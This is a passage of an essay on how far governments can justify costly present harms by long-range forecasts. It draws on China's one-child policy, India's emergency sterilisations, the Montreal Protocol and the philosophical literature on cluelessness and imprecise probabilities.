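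The difference between the two futures can be much harder to predict than either one. Suppose the wellbeing of everyone in the region over the century adds up to 10 million units. A forecast within 1 percent of that total would be extraordinarily good, but 1 percent is 100,000 units, as much as the dam is supposed to add.

Predictions of a policy's effects are also harder to check, because a government can follow only one policy at a time and nobody sees what a different one would have done. Yet the political scientist Paul Poast, another commentator on the 25-year study, pointed out that policymakers gain little from knowing only the probability that Iran will declare itself a nuclear power. They would rather know how much tighter or looser sanctions would change that probability. Tetlock and colleagues agreed.

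Yet it is sometimes easier to know what effect an act has than to predict what will happen. Doctors can't predict the year in which a patient will die, but a trial that randomly assigns patients to a drug or a placebo can show that the drug prolongs life. Other influences on survival are present in both groups, so they largely cancel out in the comparison. Our inability to predict the next century therefore doesn't prove that we can't know how any act will affect it.

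Randomised trials also let researchers test how well people predict effects. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined 53,298 forecasts submitted for 100 research projects, and had results for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. Specialists in a field predicted its results no better than other people, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

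In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis found that only 65 percent of individual academic experts could identify the more effective of two policies in a set of seven trials, where guessing would give 50 percent. Choosing between two policies should be easier than estimating an effect. In another experiment, 511 people predicted the results of seven trials that had measured effects lasting at least five years. Experienced forecasters and academics did better than lay people, but neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks.

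Statistical models provide more hopeful evidence. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* compares predictions of the effects of development programmes 1 to 20 years ahead with trial results. The error grew only gradually over that period. However, the method predicts later effects from measured early ones. It could help a government decide whether to continue a programme, but a government that is still deciding whether to clear a town has no early effects to measure.

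A government that imposes a policy on a whole country usually has no comparison group either, so it has to rely on a projection of what would happen without the policy. Two large population programmes of the twentieth century show how bad the results can be.

### China's one-child policy

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced the scientific origins of China's one-child policy in *Just One Child* (2008) and earlier articles. The policy's best-known scientific advocate was Song Jian, a specialist in missile control. At a congress in Helsinki in 1978, he learned of European work that applied control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, to population. The European researchers were influenced by the Club of Rome, which had warned that growth would exhaust the world's resources. Song and his colleagues used computers, which few Chinese social scientists had, to project China's population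 a hundred years ahead.

China had a little under a billion people. The group calculated that if women went on having 3.0 children each, as they had in 1975, there would be 4.26 billion Chinese by 2080. At 2.3 children, the group's figure for 1978, there would be 2.12 billion. If every couple soon had only one child, the population would peak at about 1.05 billion and fall to 370 million. The group also estimated that China's ideal population in a century would be between 650 and 700 million, and recommended one child for all couples.

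The arithmetic was sound, but the figure of 4.26 billion assumed that fertility would stay the same for a century. Chinese fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by 1978, after a decade of later marriage, longer gaps between births and increasingly forceful official pressure. The choice of assumption also matters more the further the projection goes. The highest of these projections for 2000 was about a third above the lowest, but for 2080 it was more than eleven times as high.

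Greenhalgh argues that the group's model also treated fertility as something the state could set, and left out parents' need for a son to work the land and support them in old age. At a conference in Chengdu in December 1979, Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a provincial Party school, raised these problems. He warned of rapid ageing and hardship in the villages, and proposed allowing two children with a long gap between them. Greenhalgh argues that the projections helped defeat such alternatives because they looked precise and had the prestige of military science. Others think Song had less influence, because senior officials were already urging couples to stop at one child in 1979. Either way, leaders had the warnings and a milder option before the Party published an open letter in September 1980 asking its members to have only one child.

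The harm was severe and soon visible. In 1983 alone, at the height of one campaign, doctors sterilised more than 20 million people, most of them women, and performed over 14 million abortions. Many of these operations were forced. As parents found ways to make sure their only child was a boy, the number of boys born for every 100 girls rose from about 107 to around 120 in the 2000s.

China's population never came near 4 billion, but that doesn't show that the one-child policy worked, because the projection was for a China without it. Officials have claimed that the policy prevented 400 million births. The demographers Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang argued in 2013 that this is a myth, since most of the fall in fertility came before 1980 and development would have lowered it further anyway. In 2017 another demographer, Daniel Goodkind, defended a total of about that size for all of China's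 birth restrictions since 1970. Even with decades of census data, these demographers disagreed by hundreds of millions about the effect of the restrictions, and Song's group had tried to settle a similar question a century in advance.

China's population has been falling since 2022. In 2024 the United Nations projected that it would be about 630 million in 2100, close to the group's ideal but twenty years later. The government no longer wants this decline. It allowed two children from 2016 and three from 2021, and in 2025 it began paying parents a yearly subsidy for each young child. Planners can come close to predicting a number and still be wrong about whether people will welcome it. In the terms of the reservoir plan, the same outcome now counts less towards p, the chance of success, and more towards q, the chance of backfire.

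The open letter had suggested that a different policy might be possible in thirty years, but it didn't say what evidence would lead to an earlier change. Fertility fell below replacement level in the early 1990s, yet the one-child rule continued, with exemptions, for more than twenty years afterward.

### Sterilisation in India

In June 1975 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and jailed opponents. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his main causes. In the year to March 1977, doctors sterilised more than 8 million people, almost twice the official target of 4.3 million and about three times as many as the year before. Officials withheld pay, licences and ration cards from people who refused sterilisation or failed to bring in others. The Shah Commission, which investigated the emergency, recorded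 1,774 deaths connected with the operations.

Western writers had spent a decade predicting disaster for India. William and Paul Paddock argued in *Famine 1975!* (1967) that the country was beyond saving and that the United States should send its food elsewhere. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. These forecasts were less closely tied to policy than Song's projections. India had its own family planning programme before either book appeared, and the emergency gave officials powers they would otherwise have lacked. But the sense that time had run out was part of the official case. In its population policy of April 1976, the government argued that waiting for education and economic growth to lower the birth rate was not practical.

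By then the famine forecasts were already proving wrong. New varieties, irrigation and fertiliser had raised India's wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to nearly 29 million in 1976, and the total grain harvest of 1975–76 was a record. The country still had shortages and a great deal of hunger, but no famine on the predicted scale.

Warnings can help to prevent the disasters they predict, as defenders of such forecasts often point out, and this is one reason a failed forecast may have been useful. This defence doesn't fit Ehrlich's forecast well, since he had written that nothing could prevent a large rise in the world's death rate, which then fell. It also doesn't support the sterilisation campaign, because India had already imported its new wheat seed in the mid-1960s.

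Even a correct famine forecast would have been a poor defence of the campaign, because the operations could do little to prevent a famine. If each of the 8 million operations prevented two births, India would eventually have had 16 million fewer people to feed, about 2.5 percent of its population at the time. Many of the men already had large families, so the reduction may have been smaller. By comparison, the wheat harvest had more than doubled in about a decade.

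The campaign also damaged its own cause. Voters threw out the government in March 1977, and sterilisation was among their main grievances in the north. The next year, the number of sterilisations fell below a million, well under the level before the emergency, and vasectomy has never regained its place in Indian family planning.

### The Montreal Protocol

A costly policy with a distant benefit can also succeed. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were drifting into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Some CFCs last for a century or so, so much of the benefit of cutting them would go to people not yet born. Governments agreed to cut them in the Montreal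 Protocol of September 1987. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion by 2075 and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

That estimate was a long projection too, and it depended on guesses about population and medicine in the 2070s. The link between cutting CFCs and protecting ozone had much better support. Chemists had measured in the laboratory how a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, and had found both CFCs and reactive chlorine in the upper atmosphere. When the negotiators met, researchers were still arguing about what had caused the hole in the ozone layer that British scientists had reported over Antarctica in 1985. Aircraft measurements made in the weeks around the signing tied the hole to chlorine. Nobody had to predict the next century's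 politics or economy to conclude that less CFC would mean less chlorine and more ozone.

The first commitments under the Montreal Protocol were modest. Industrial countries would freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by a fifth and later by half, over about ten years. The treaty required its members to review these limits against the latest science at least every four years. As the evidence grew stronger, they agreed in 1990 to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries moved their own deadline to 1996.

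This arrangement reduced the need for foresight. Millner and Heyen (2020), in *Prediction*, used a mathematical model to show that short-range predictions can partly replace long-range ones if people can adjust their decisions as they go. The treaty's members could do this, and a company that gave up CFCs too early could have gone back to them. Most people whom doctors sterilised in China and India could not get their fertility back. The reservoir plan is closer to sterilisation, because nobody can rebuild a community after fifty years under water.

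Regular measurement also helped people catch mistakes, which Popper thought was possible only with open and gradual reform. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to phase them down as well. In 2018 scientists at monitoring stations reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

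Countries have now phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls. In a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, scientists expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Part of the benefit is therefore still a forecast, but the people who rely on it can check it against measurements of chlorine in the upper atmosphere, which has been falling since the late 1990s.

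### The limits of chosen cases

These cases differ in too many other ways to prove that a measured mechanism, commitments in stages and regular review make a costly means succeed. The Montreal Protocol mostly cost money, and chemical companies soon found cheap substitutes. By the fourth premise, it therefore needed less evidence than a programme of forced operations. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, while the population programmes tried to change the private decisions of hundreds of millions of people. Any of these differences could partly explain why the outcomes differed.

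The climate treaties show that the three features are not enough for a policy to succeed. Physicists have measured how carbon dioxide traps heat, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set its targets in stages, and governments have reviewed the science every few years since 1990. Yet by 2019 the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50% higher than in 1990. The treaties may have kept emissions from rising even further, but they did not reduce them the way the Montreal Protocol reduced the use of ozone-depleting chemicals.

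Researchers also can't estimate from three famous cases how often long projections mislead governments. People remember the one-child policy because it did so much harm and the Montreal Protocol because it did so much good. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need a list of policies that governments had defended with long projections, chosen without regard to how they turned out. The list would have to include less famous projects, such as sewers and sea walls that engineers built larger than their own generation needed. If most of those did what their builders promised, a reservoir with a well-tested design might have much better prospects than the history of population control suggests.

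## When unknown consequences cancel out and when they do not

People judge the Montreal Protocol by what it did to chlorine and ozone, but it must have had countless other effects that nobody has traced. Some chemists who would have worked on CFCs probably took jobs in other cities and met different partners. Any children they had are consequences of the treaty, and so is everything those children do. Nobody could have predicted this in 1987. Every act has consequences like these, and if they outweigh the ones people can foresee, it is hard to see how anyone could judge an act by its results.

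Philosophers call it cluelessness when we have no adequate grounds to say which of two acts has the better total consequences. Whether the unknown effects cancel out matters a lot to the case for a harmful means. If they do, a defender of the means cannot use them to justify the visible harm.

### How a short delay leads to different people

Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The helper and the lady then get everywhere at slightly different times, and they delay or speed up others by a few seconds. Some of those others will conceive a child that day. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, as MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) note in *The paralysis argument*, so a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and therefore which child is born.

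The consequences of helping the old lady then include that child's whole life, the lives of the child's descendants, and the lives of everyone whose timing any of them disturbs. MacAskill and Mogensen apply the point to road accidents, which kill about 100 people a day in the United States. A drive to buy milk may cause some fatal accidents and prevent others, and in the long run these could number in the thousands or perhaps millions.

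Clearing a town has such effects on a much larger scale. Thousands of people move house, change jobs and meet different neighbours. Within a few generations, the region's population will be mostly people who would not have existed if the town had stayed.

### Ripples and random walks

One old argument for ignoring unknown long-run consequences is that effects fade. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that after enough time an act's effects amount only to "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area", and in 1973 J. J. C. Smart compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond. Greaves quotes both and notes that Moore was tentative, but answers that the facts about conception make the idea implausible. The difference between one person's life and another's is usually much greater than the good of helping someone across a road once, and the number of changed lives grows with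 each generation.

A modern defence of Moore concerns the chances of events instead of the events themselves. Placing the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle affects which card comes up, but doesn't make any card more likely than another. Shiller argues in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* that history shuffles the results of routine acts similarly, provided that genuinely chancy events are common. Even if he is right, the actual future still depends on what we do. He also allows that some acts have a lasting influence, and planners build dams for that purpose.

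The other reassurance is that the good and bad effects will cancel. Greaves replies with a result about random walks. Suppose a walker tosses a coin repeatedly, stepping right for heads and left for tails. The average position over many such walks is zero, but the typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses. It is about 8 steps after 100 tosses, 80 after 10,000 and 800 after a million, so most of the steps cancel but the remainder keeps growing.

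Suppose that clearing the town for the reservoir changes 10,000 later events in unforeseeable ways, and that each change is equally likely to add or remove 100 units of wellbeing. The net effect will typically be a gain or loss of about 8,000 units, eight times the town's loss. Even if the dam never supplies any water, clearing the town has about a 46 percent chance of turning out for the best. This calculation treats the changes as independent. If they tend to push in the same direction, the net effect will be larger still. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 percent confident that one act will turn out better than another.

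### Lenman's objection and the move to expected value

The philosopher James Lenman argued from this kind of ignorance against consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right. In a story from his *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), which Shiller quotes, a bandit named Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. On a whim, he spares a pregnant woman, Angie, who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If only actual results matter, sparing her may have been wrong.

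MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out the argument. The foreseeable consequences of most morally important acts are a tiny fraction of their actual consequences. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether someone acted rightly. We could not tell even whether Hitler acted wrongly when he began the Holocaust, because its effects on later births were enormous. But we can tell that he acted wrongly, so, according to the argument, consequentialism must be false.

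A consequentialist could accept the ignorance and insist that the theory is true anyway. Slater, writing in *The Journal of Ethics* in 2026, doubts that this response will satisfy many people. It wouldn't help the reservoir's defenders, who say they know that clearing the town is justified. Opponents of consequentialism face the problem too, because, as Greaves points out, any plausible moral theory gives some weight to good and bad consequences.

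Her own solution is to judge acts by their expected consequences. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is another in which walking past her does. We have no reason to think either story more likely, so we should give them the same probability.

The same reasoning applies to clearing the town. Let D be the harm the dictator would do, r the probability that he rises to power only if the government clears the town, and s the probability that he does so only if it leaves the town alone. The chance of a dictator adds (s − r)D to the plan's expected value. If r and s are equal, it adds nothing, however large D is. The 10,000 changed events also add nothing, because each is as likely to help as to harm. If the dam supplies no water, the plan's expected value is −1,000, despite the 46 percent chance that clearing the town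 turns out well.

### The principle of indifference

Lenman had anticipated this solution and objected that it relies on the principle of indifference, according to which we should consider two possibilities equally probable if the evidence gives us no more reason to believe one than the other. This seems right for a coin if all we know is that it has two sides. Greaves accepts that her reply needs some version of the principle and admits that the unrestricted version leads to contradictions.

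In her example, you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that every book has a cover of a single colour. You have no evidence about whether the book will be red, so the principle seems to give red a probability of one half. But you also have no evidence about which colour it will be, and if you list five possible colours, red gets one fifth. The answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities, which philosophers call the problem of multiple partitions.

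Many philosophers have rejected the principle of indifference altogether. Greaves thinks this goes too far. To turn the results of a medical trial into probabilities, researchers have to start with some probabilities, and they usually choose ones that favour no particular answer. Someone who refused all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, Mason (2004) similarly argued that we cannot defend the principle independently but cannot do without it in practical reasoning.

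Greaves admits that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle holds, but there is a good reason to trust it in the case of the old lady. The stories about the dictator come in matching pairs, so if we split the story in which helping her leads to a dictator into ten more detailed ones, we can split the story in which walking past her does so into ten as well. The two sides stay equal however finely we divide them, unlike on the bookshelf, where we can split "not red" into blue, green and other colours without splitting "red" in the same way.

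### When the visible cost stands alone

Unknown effects that are symmetrical in this way drop out of the calculation, and only the foreseeable effects remain. Defenders of a costly means therefore can't justify it by saying that it may do great good in ways nobody can foresee. Leaving the town alone could also do such good, so without a specific reason to expect more from clearing it, the plan is worth −1,000. An opponent can't appeal to unforeseeable disasters either, since leaving the town alone could lead to those too.

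Unknown effects that will typically come to 8,000 units make it much harder to predict how things will turn out, but they don't make the town's loss of 1,000 units any smaller. One might object that the loss hardly matters by comparison. MIT OpenCourseWare gives a good answer to a similar thought of Lenman's: a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

The cancellation assumes that a harm and a benefit of the same size have equal moral weight, which many people deny. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine magic dice that earn whoever rolls them a dollar, but each roll also either saves someone's life or kills someone, with roughly equal chances. Most people who think that harming is worse than failing to help would refuse to roll. But almost any act will cause some deaths and prevent others in unforeseeable ways, so by the same reasoning they should do as little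 as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen present this conclusion as absurd and as a problem for such views. This reasoning gives the reservoir's opponents little help, because it would also forbid the townspeople from doing ordinary things such as driving to the shops.

### Complex cluelessness

Greaves calls the case of the old lady simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of the other, and some reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

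Greaves's main example is a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out bednets. There is good evidence about how many young children the nets save. But saving children also affects the size of the population, probably for generations. The combined effect on other people could be much larger than the benefit to the children, and there are reasonable arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Greaves also mentions a worry that foreign-funded health care might reduce the pressure on governments to provide it. None of these arguments has an exact counterpart on the other side, so they don't cancel by symmetry. No plausible principle requires us to give a claim a probability of one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

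A defence that appeals to a distant end usually creates a case of this kind. The defender has to explain how the sacrifice will lead to the promised good, and from that explanation we can often see how it could do harm instead. The water meant to supply the region through a drier century could also draw a city into the valley below the dam. The chance of success depends mainly on the climate and the engineering, while the chance of backfire also depends on where people move and whether later governments pay for repairs. We therefore have no reason to assume that p and q are equal.

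The principle of indifference can't supply the missing probabilities, because its answer depends on how we list the outcomes. Suppose we list four: the dam works, it bursts, it runs dry after a city has come to depend on it, or it makes no difference. If we give each a probability of 25 percent, backfire is twice as likely as success. If we list two kinds of success and one kind of backfire instead, success is twice as likely. These probabilities are also too high, since on the evidence neither p nor q is more than 5 percent.

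*Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich 2025) explains why planned long-term effects cause this trouble when accidental ones usually don't. A light switch works whatever the weather and whoever is in the room, which Friederich calls insensitive causation. Helping an old lady leads to the birth of a particular child only if countless other details are exactly right, which he calls sensitive causation. Cluelessness tends to be complex when we have reason to think an act will have important unforeseeable effects through insensitive causation. The reservoir's defender needs the dam to work under a wide range of conditions, and an act with that much influence over the next century could also do lasting harm. Friederich also argues that serious attempts to improve the long-term future are prone to backfiring.

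Some defences avoid the problem because the evidence shows how to weigh the reasons. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had grounds to worry that substitutes for CFCs might also do harm, as hydrofluorocarbons later did. But chemists had measured what chlorine does to ozone, so the reason to restrict CFCs was solid, while the worry about substitutes was mostly speculation. An opponent also has to do more than imagine a disaster. If someone objects only that clearing the town might lead to a dictator, the matching possibility that leaving it alone might lead to one cancels the objection. But the possibility that a city will grow below the dam and depend on it has no such counterpart.

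Greaves considers a sceptic who denies that complex cluelessness is a special predicament and says that we should simply settle on some probabilities and calculate the expected value. Her alternative is to keep every probability assignment that the evidence allows. She also notes that people face the same conditions when they choose a degree course or decide whether to give up caffeine, and few of them feel paralysed. But a student can choose between two courses without believing that either is better. A government that destroys a town for the sake of the next century is claiming that destroying it is better than leaving it alone, and an arbitrary choice of probabilities doesn't support that claim.

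### Large benefits and large harms in the near term

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006) that some near-term effects are large enough to decide what we should do, even when we don't know the long-run effects. Suppose a terrorist is about to set off a nuclear bomb in Manhattan. Stopping the attack will change who is born and might lead to the birth of another Hitler. We should obviously still stop it, because that would save millions of lives and the distant future is radically uncertain whether or not the bomb goes off.

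Cowen contrasts this with one of Lenman's examples. The Allies must choose between two beaches for the D-Day landings. They have no military reason to prefer either, but landing at one will break a dog's leg. Lenman doubts that the dog matters much when the fate of Europe is at stake. Cowen changes the example so that one landing will kill a hundred civilians, and says the Allies should obviously choose the other beach.

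He explains the difference with his Principle of Roughness. If we judge Beethoven and Mozart to be roughly equal, finding one more short piano piece by Beethoven needn't change our minds, but finding fifty more great symphonies probably would. In the same way, a near-term effect can settle a choice only if it is large compared with our uncertainty about everything else.

The reasoning applies to harms as much as to benefits. The hundred civilians are a near-term harm, and Cowen says we should pay special attention to very bad consequences as well as very good ones. For the reservoir, the distant part of the calculation, 100,000(p − q), lies between −5,000 and +5,000. A near-term harm or benefit above 5,000 units would therefore settle whether to build the dam. The actual harm of 1,000 is a strong consideration against the dam, but it isn't enough to settle the matter.

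The Manhattan bomb is also an easier case than most costly means. Cowen thinks that stopping it would probably make the long run better too, since a successful attack could encourage others. Someone who defends a costly means claims instead that it does harm in the near term but good in the long run, and we can't reject that claim just because the near-term harm is large.

Cowen also argues from the possibility that the world has little time left. If an asteroid struck soon, for example, only the near-term effects would count. He says this possibility should be decisive if we could estimate nothing about the longer run. But we can sometimes estimate a little. If there is a 10 percent chance that some disaster will empty the region before anyone needs the water, the reservoir's range narrows only slightly, to between −5,500 and +3,500.

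Cowen also argues that even a slight idea about the major consequences can be enough to justify a choice. If one beach would be better in a windstorm, and the Allies know nothing else that distinguishes the two, they should choose that beach even though a windstorm is unlikely. The reservoir's defender could use the same argument for the dam's possible benefit only if there were no comparable reason against it. The dam might also backfire, so the evidence would have to show that success is at least one percentage point more likely than backfire.

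Cowen says we should commit ourselves to important ends but remain highly uncertain about how to reach them, like a gambler who bets on the slightly favoured number on a crooked roulette wheel but still expects to lose most of the time. He does suggest that the incidental harms of pursuing a great goal may matter less than we thought. That might excuse a dog's broken leg, but losing a town is a major harm by his own standard, because no well-meaning observer would dispute that it is bad.

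### Whether the two kinds can be separated

Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Greaves's own example of helping the old lady gives some support to this doubt. Friederich points out that someone who helps her is more likely to befriend her later, or to fall in love with her son, than someone who walks past. These possibilities have no exact counterparts, so even this case isn't perfectly symmetrical.

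Friederich suggests relaxing the definition, so that cluelessness is simple if we have no reason to think that either act's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be substantially better than the other's. This fits the example, but it makes the distinction a matter of degree, because we have to decide what counts as substantial.

For a costly means, we can compare the possible imbalance with the visible loss. Suppose the evidence shows that p and q differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The reservoir's distant effects then change the plan's value by at most 100 units. Since the visible loss is 1,000 units, the plan is worth between −1,100 and −900, which is a net loss even if p and q are not exactly equal.

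That result depends on how much is at stake. With the dam that could do 100 million units of good or harm, even a tiny gap between p and q would outweigh the loss of the town. If the stakes are large enough, even helping the old lady across the road could become a case of complex cluelessness.

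## When the evidence supports only a range of probabilities

A planner who won't pick arbitrary probabilities for the reservoir can instead keep every probability assignment that the evidence allows, as Greaves suggested. Philosophers call the collection of these assignments a credal set. In the reservoir's credal set, one assignment gives success a probability of 5 percent and backfire 0 percent, another reverses those numbers, and a third gives both 2 percent. The planner doesn't have to say which assignment is correct.

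Kollin and colleagues give two reasons for using such a set. A single number is often arbitrary, because someone who says 3.2 percent may have no reason to prefer it to 2.9 percent. A precise number also misrepresents evidence that is sparse or ambiguous.

Each member of the set assigns probabilities to all the outcomes together, so the set can include information that separate ranges for p and q leave out. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of success between 2 and 5 percent and shows that the chance of backfire is always two percentage points lower, perhaps because both rise with the number of people who come to rely on the dam. The two ranges overlap, yet the plan is worth +1,000 units under every member of the set. A defender who could establish such a link would have a good case without knowing either probability, but nobody has established one for the reservoir as described.

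### Better on every assignment

A single assignment of probabilities lets us rank acts by expected value. A credal set contains several such assignments, and their rankings may conflict. Under the rule that Kollin and colleagues use, one act is better than another only if its expected value is at least as high under every assignment in the set and higher under at least one. If one act has the higher expected value under some assignments and the other act does under others, the two are incomparable.

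Incomparable acts are not equally good. If two acts were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But if the government added compensation worth 100 units for the townspeople, the value of the reservoir plan would range from −5,900 to +4,100 instead of from −6,000 to +4,000. That range still includes zero, the value of leaving the town alone, so the plan would be neither better nor worse.

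A decision maker also needs a rule for cases where no act is best. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) examines maximality, a rule that permits any act unless some available alternative is better. Mogensen doesn't claim that it is the only correct rule. Its main attraction is that it never requires people to prefer one act to another when some of the probability functions in their credal set don't rank that act higher.

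Maximality does forbid some acts. Suppose engineers find a site upstream where the same dam would do only 500 units of harm, with the same chances of success and backfire. Under every probability function in the credal set, the upstream dam is worth 500 units more than the original, so maximality forbids clearing the original town. The government can know this without knowing whether to build a dam at all. A defender of a harmful means therefore has to consider milder ways of pursuing the same end, even if nobody can predict whether the end will be achieved.

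### The two charities

Mogensen applied maximality to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation, the bednet charity in Greaves's example, saved a young child's life for about $4,500, according to a 2018 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell. The malaria charity looks better if we count only these immediate benefits. Mogensen argued that once we also count the long-run effects of saving lives that troubled Greaves, someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer either charity.

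Kollin and colleagues put invented numbers on this choice. Their example has two children and a group of future people, who do badly if the world's resources run out.

| Value to each | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donate to the malaria charity | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Donate to the wish-granting charity | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

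If the donor grants a wish, resources run out with a probability of 30 percent, and the expected value is 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. If the donor saves the child from malaria, the evidence supports any probability from 30 to 80 percent. The expected value is then 10 − 30 + 35 = 15 at 30 percent and 10 − 80 + 10 = −60 at 80 percent. Saving the child is better than granting the wish at some probabilities in this range and worse at others, so maximality permits both donations.

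The malaria charity starts nine units ahead, because saving the child is worth 10 and granting the wish is worth 1. Each extra percentage point of risk to resources reduces that lead by 1.5 units, so six points cancel it. The malaria charity is better if the probability is below 36 percent and worse if it is above. If the evidence had supported only probabilities from 30 to 35 percent, the malaria charity would have been better on every member of the credal set.

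The result therefore holds only if the range is wide enough, and the example doesn't show that the real range is. Mogensen admitted that his case for a wide range rests largely on intuition, though he thought the intuition strong enough to put the burden of proof on those who deny it.

We can read the reservoir plan's range of −6,000 to +4,000 the same way. It includes zero, the value of leaving the town alone, so neither choice is better under every probability assignment in the set, and maximality permits both. The certain loss of 1,000 units applies under every assignment, but under some the distant benefit outweighs it.

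### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The reservoir's range assumes that the planners have listed all the possible outcomes. Philosophers use the word "unawareness" for cases where outcomes are missing from the list or are described too coarsely to value. An engineer making plans in 1900 would have left out desalination by reverse osmosis. An outcome such as "the region is prosperous in a century" is too coarse because it covers both a free society and a brutal one.

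Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, built an argument on unawareness in a series of essays in 2025 and restated it in June 2026 in *Cluelessness: Summary of the Argument* (DiGiovanni, 2026). DiGiovanni asks what could justify preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, counting the effects on everyone, everywhere, for all time. The argument has three premises.

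Under the normative premise, we can prefer an act on impartial grounds only if we have reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves would give it the higher expected value. This idealised self has only our evidence but can think through every possible consequence. A rule of thumb that favours the act isn't enough unless we have reason to think the rule tracks those consequences.

According to the conceptual premise, our understanding of the consequences of two acts can be too coarse to give us grounds for expecting the idealised self to rank either act higher or to rank them equally. In that case, we should not assign either act a precise expected value or force ourselves to guess which is better.

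The empirical premise is that our understanding is that coarse for every pair of acts. DiGiovanni points out that we know little about what may matter most, such as how a civilisation would develop after settling space. Altruists have also repeatedly discovered considerations that turned an apparent benefit into a possible harm. And the possibilities people think of are a biased sample, since people may be more likely to think of those they find interesting.

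If all three premises are true, nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any act to any other. But people can still have reason to be honest or compassionate, because those norms don't depend on adding up all the consequences, so DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

This conclusion is much broader than the case against the reservoir requires. It would even cast doubt on the choice between the two dam sites, because moving different people would have different unforeseen effects, so the sites might not have the same chances of success and backfire. DiGiovanni allows that we can trust our judgement about a plan's effects on a given scale if we understand the mechanisms well and have seen similar plans succeed. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators understood its effect on ozone in this way, but not its total effect on the universe. Someone can reject DiGiovanni's conclusion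 about all acts and still agree that the reservoir's planners know too little.

Being unaware of some possible outcomes widens the range. Suppose unlisted outcomes have a total probability of 2 percent, and their average value could be anywhere from −200,000 to +200,000 units. They add between −4,000 and +4,000 units to the plan's expected value, which now ranges from −10,000 to +8,000. These limits are invented too, and a real planner would struggle to defend any others.

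### Whether unawareness is ordinary uncertainty

Greaves and William MacAskill replied to the problem in a 2025 defence of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future largely determine what we ought to do now. They argue that unawareness is no more of an obstacle than ordinary uncertainty, because we always lack information that might change our decisions and can still act rationally on what we have. They also suggest adding a "catch-all" outcome to the list, much like Dominitz and Manski's residual state, but with a probability and a value.

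Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. These people might have supported spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence, because the enormous value of science had not occurred to them. In Greaves and MacAskill's view, a later discovery of this kind doesn't make an earlier decision irrational.

That may be right as a defence of the people who decided, who may have reasoned well from the short list of outcomes they considered. But it gives little reason to be confident that what they did was worthwhile, because the violence was certain and its supporters had overlooked the considerations that mattered most.

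DiGiovanni objects to the comparison with ordinary uncertainty. A gambler knows what each outcome would pay, but nobody can say what an unimagined outcome is worth, so any precise value for the catch-all is arbitrary. Zero is just as arbitrary unless we have reason to think the unknown harms and benefits balance. When we discover a new consideration, we usually learn something about those still undiscovered, but what we learn may point in several directions at once. A commenter, Robi Rahman, replied that if we have such information, we should use it to correct our estimates. DiGiovanni answered that the information is too ambiguous to show which way to correct them.

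### Acting on a fragile best guess

Gregory Lewis (2021), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, accepts that we are deeply uncertain about long-run effects but rejects using credal sets to handle that uncertainty. He would make a best guess at the probability, admit that it is fragile (further thought or evidence could easily change it), and act on it if there is no time to improve it.

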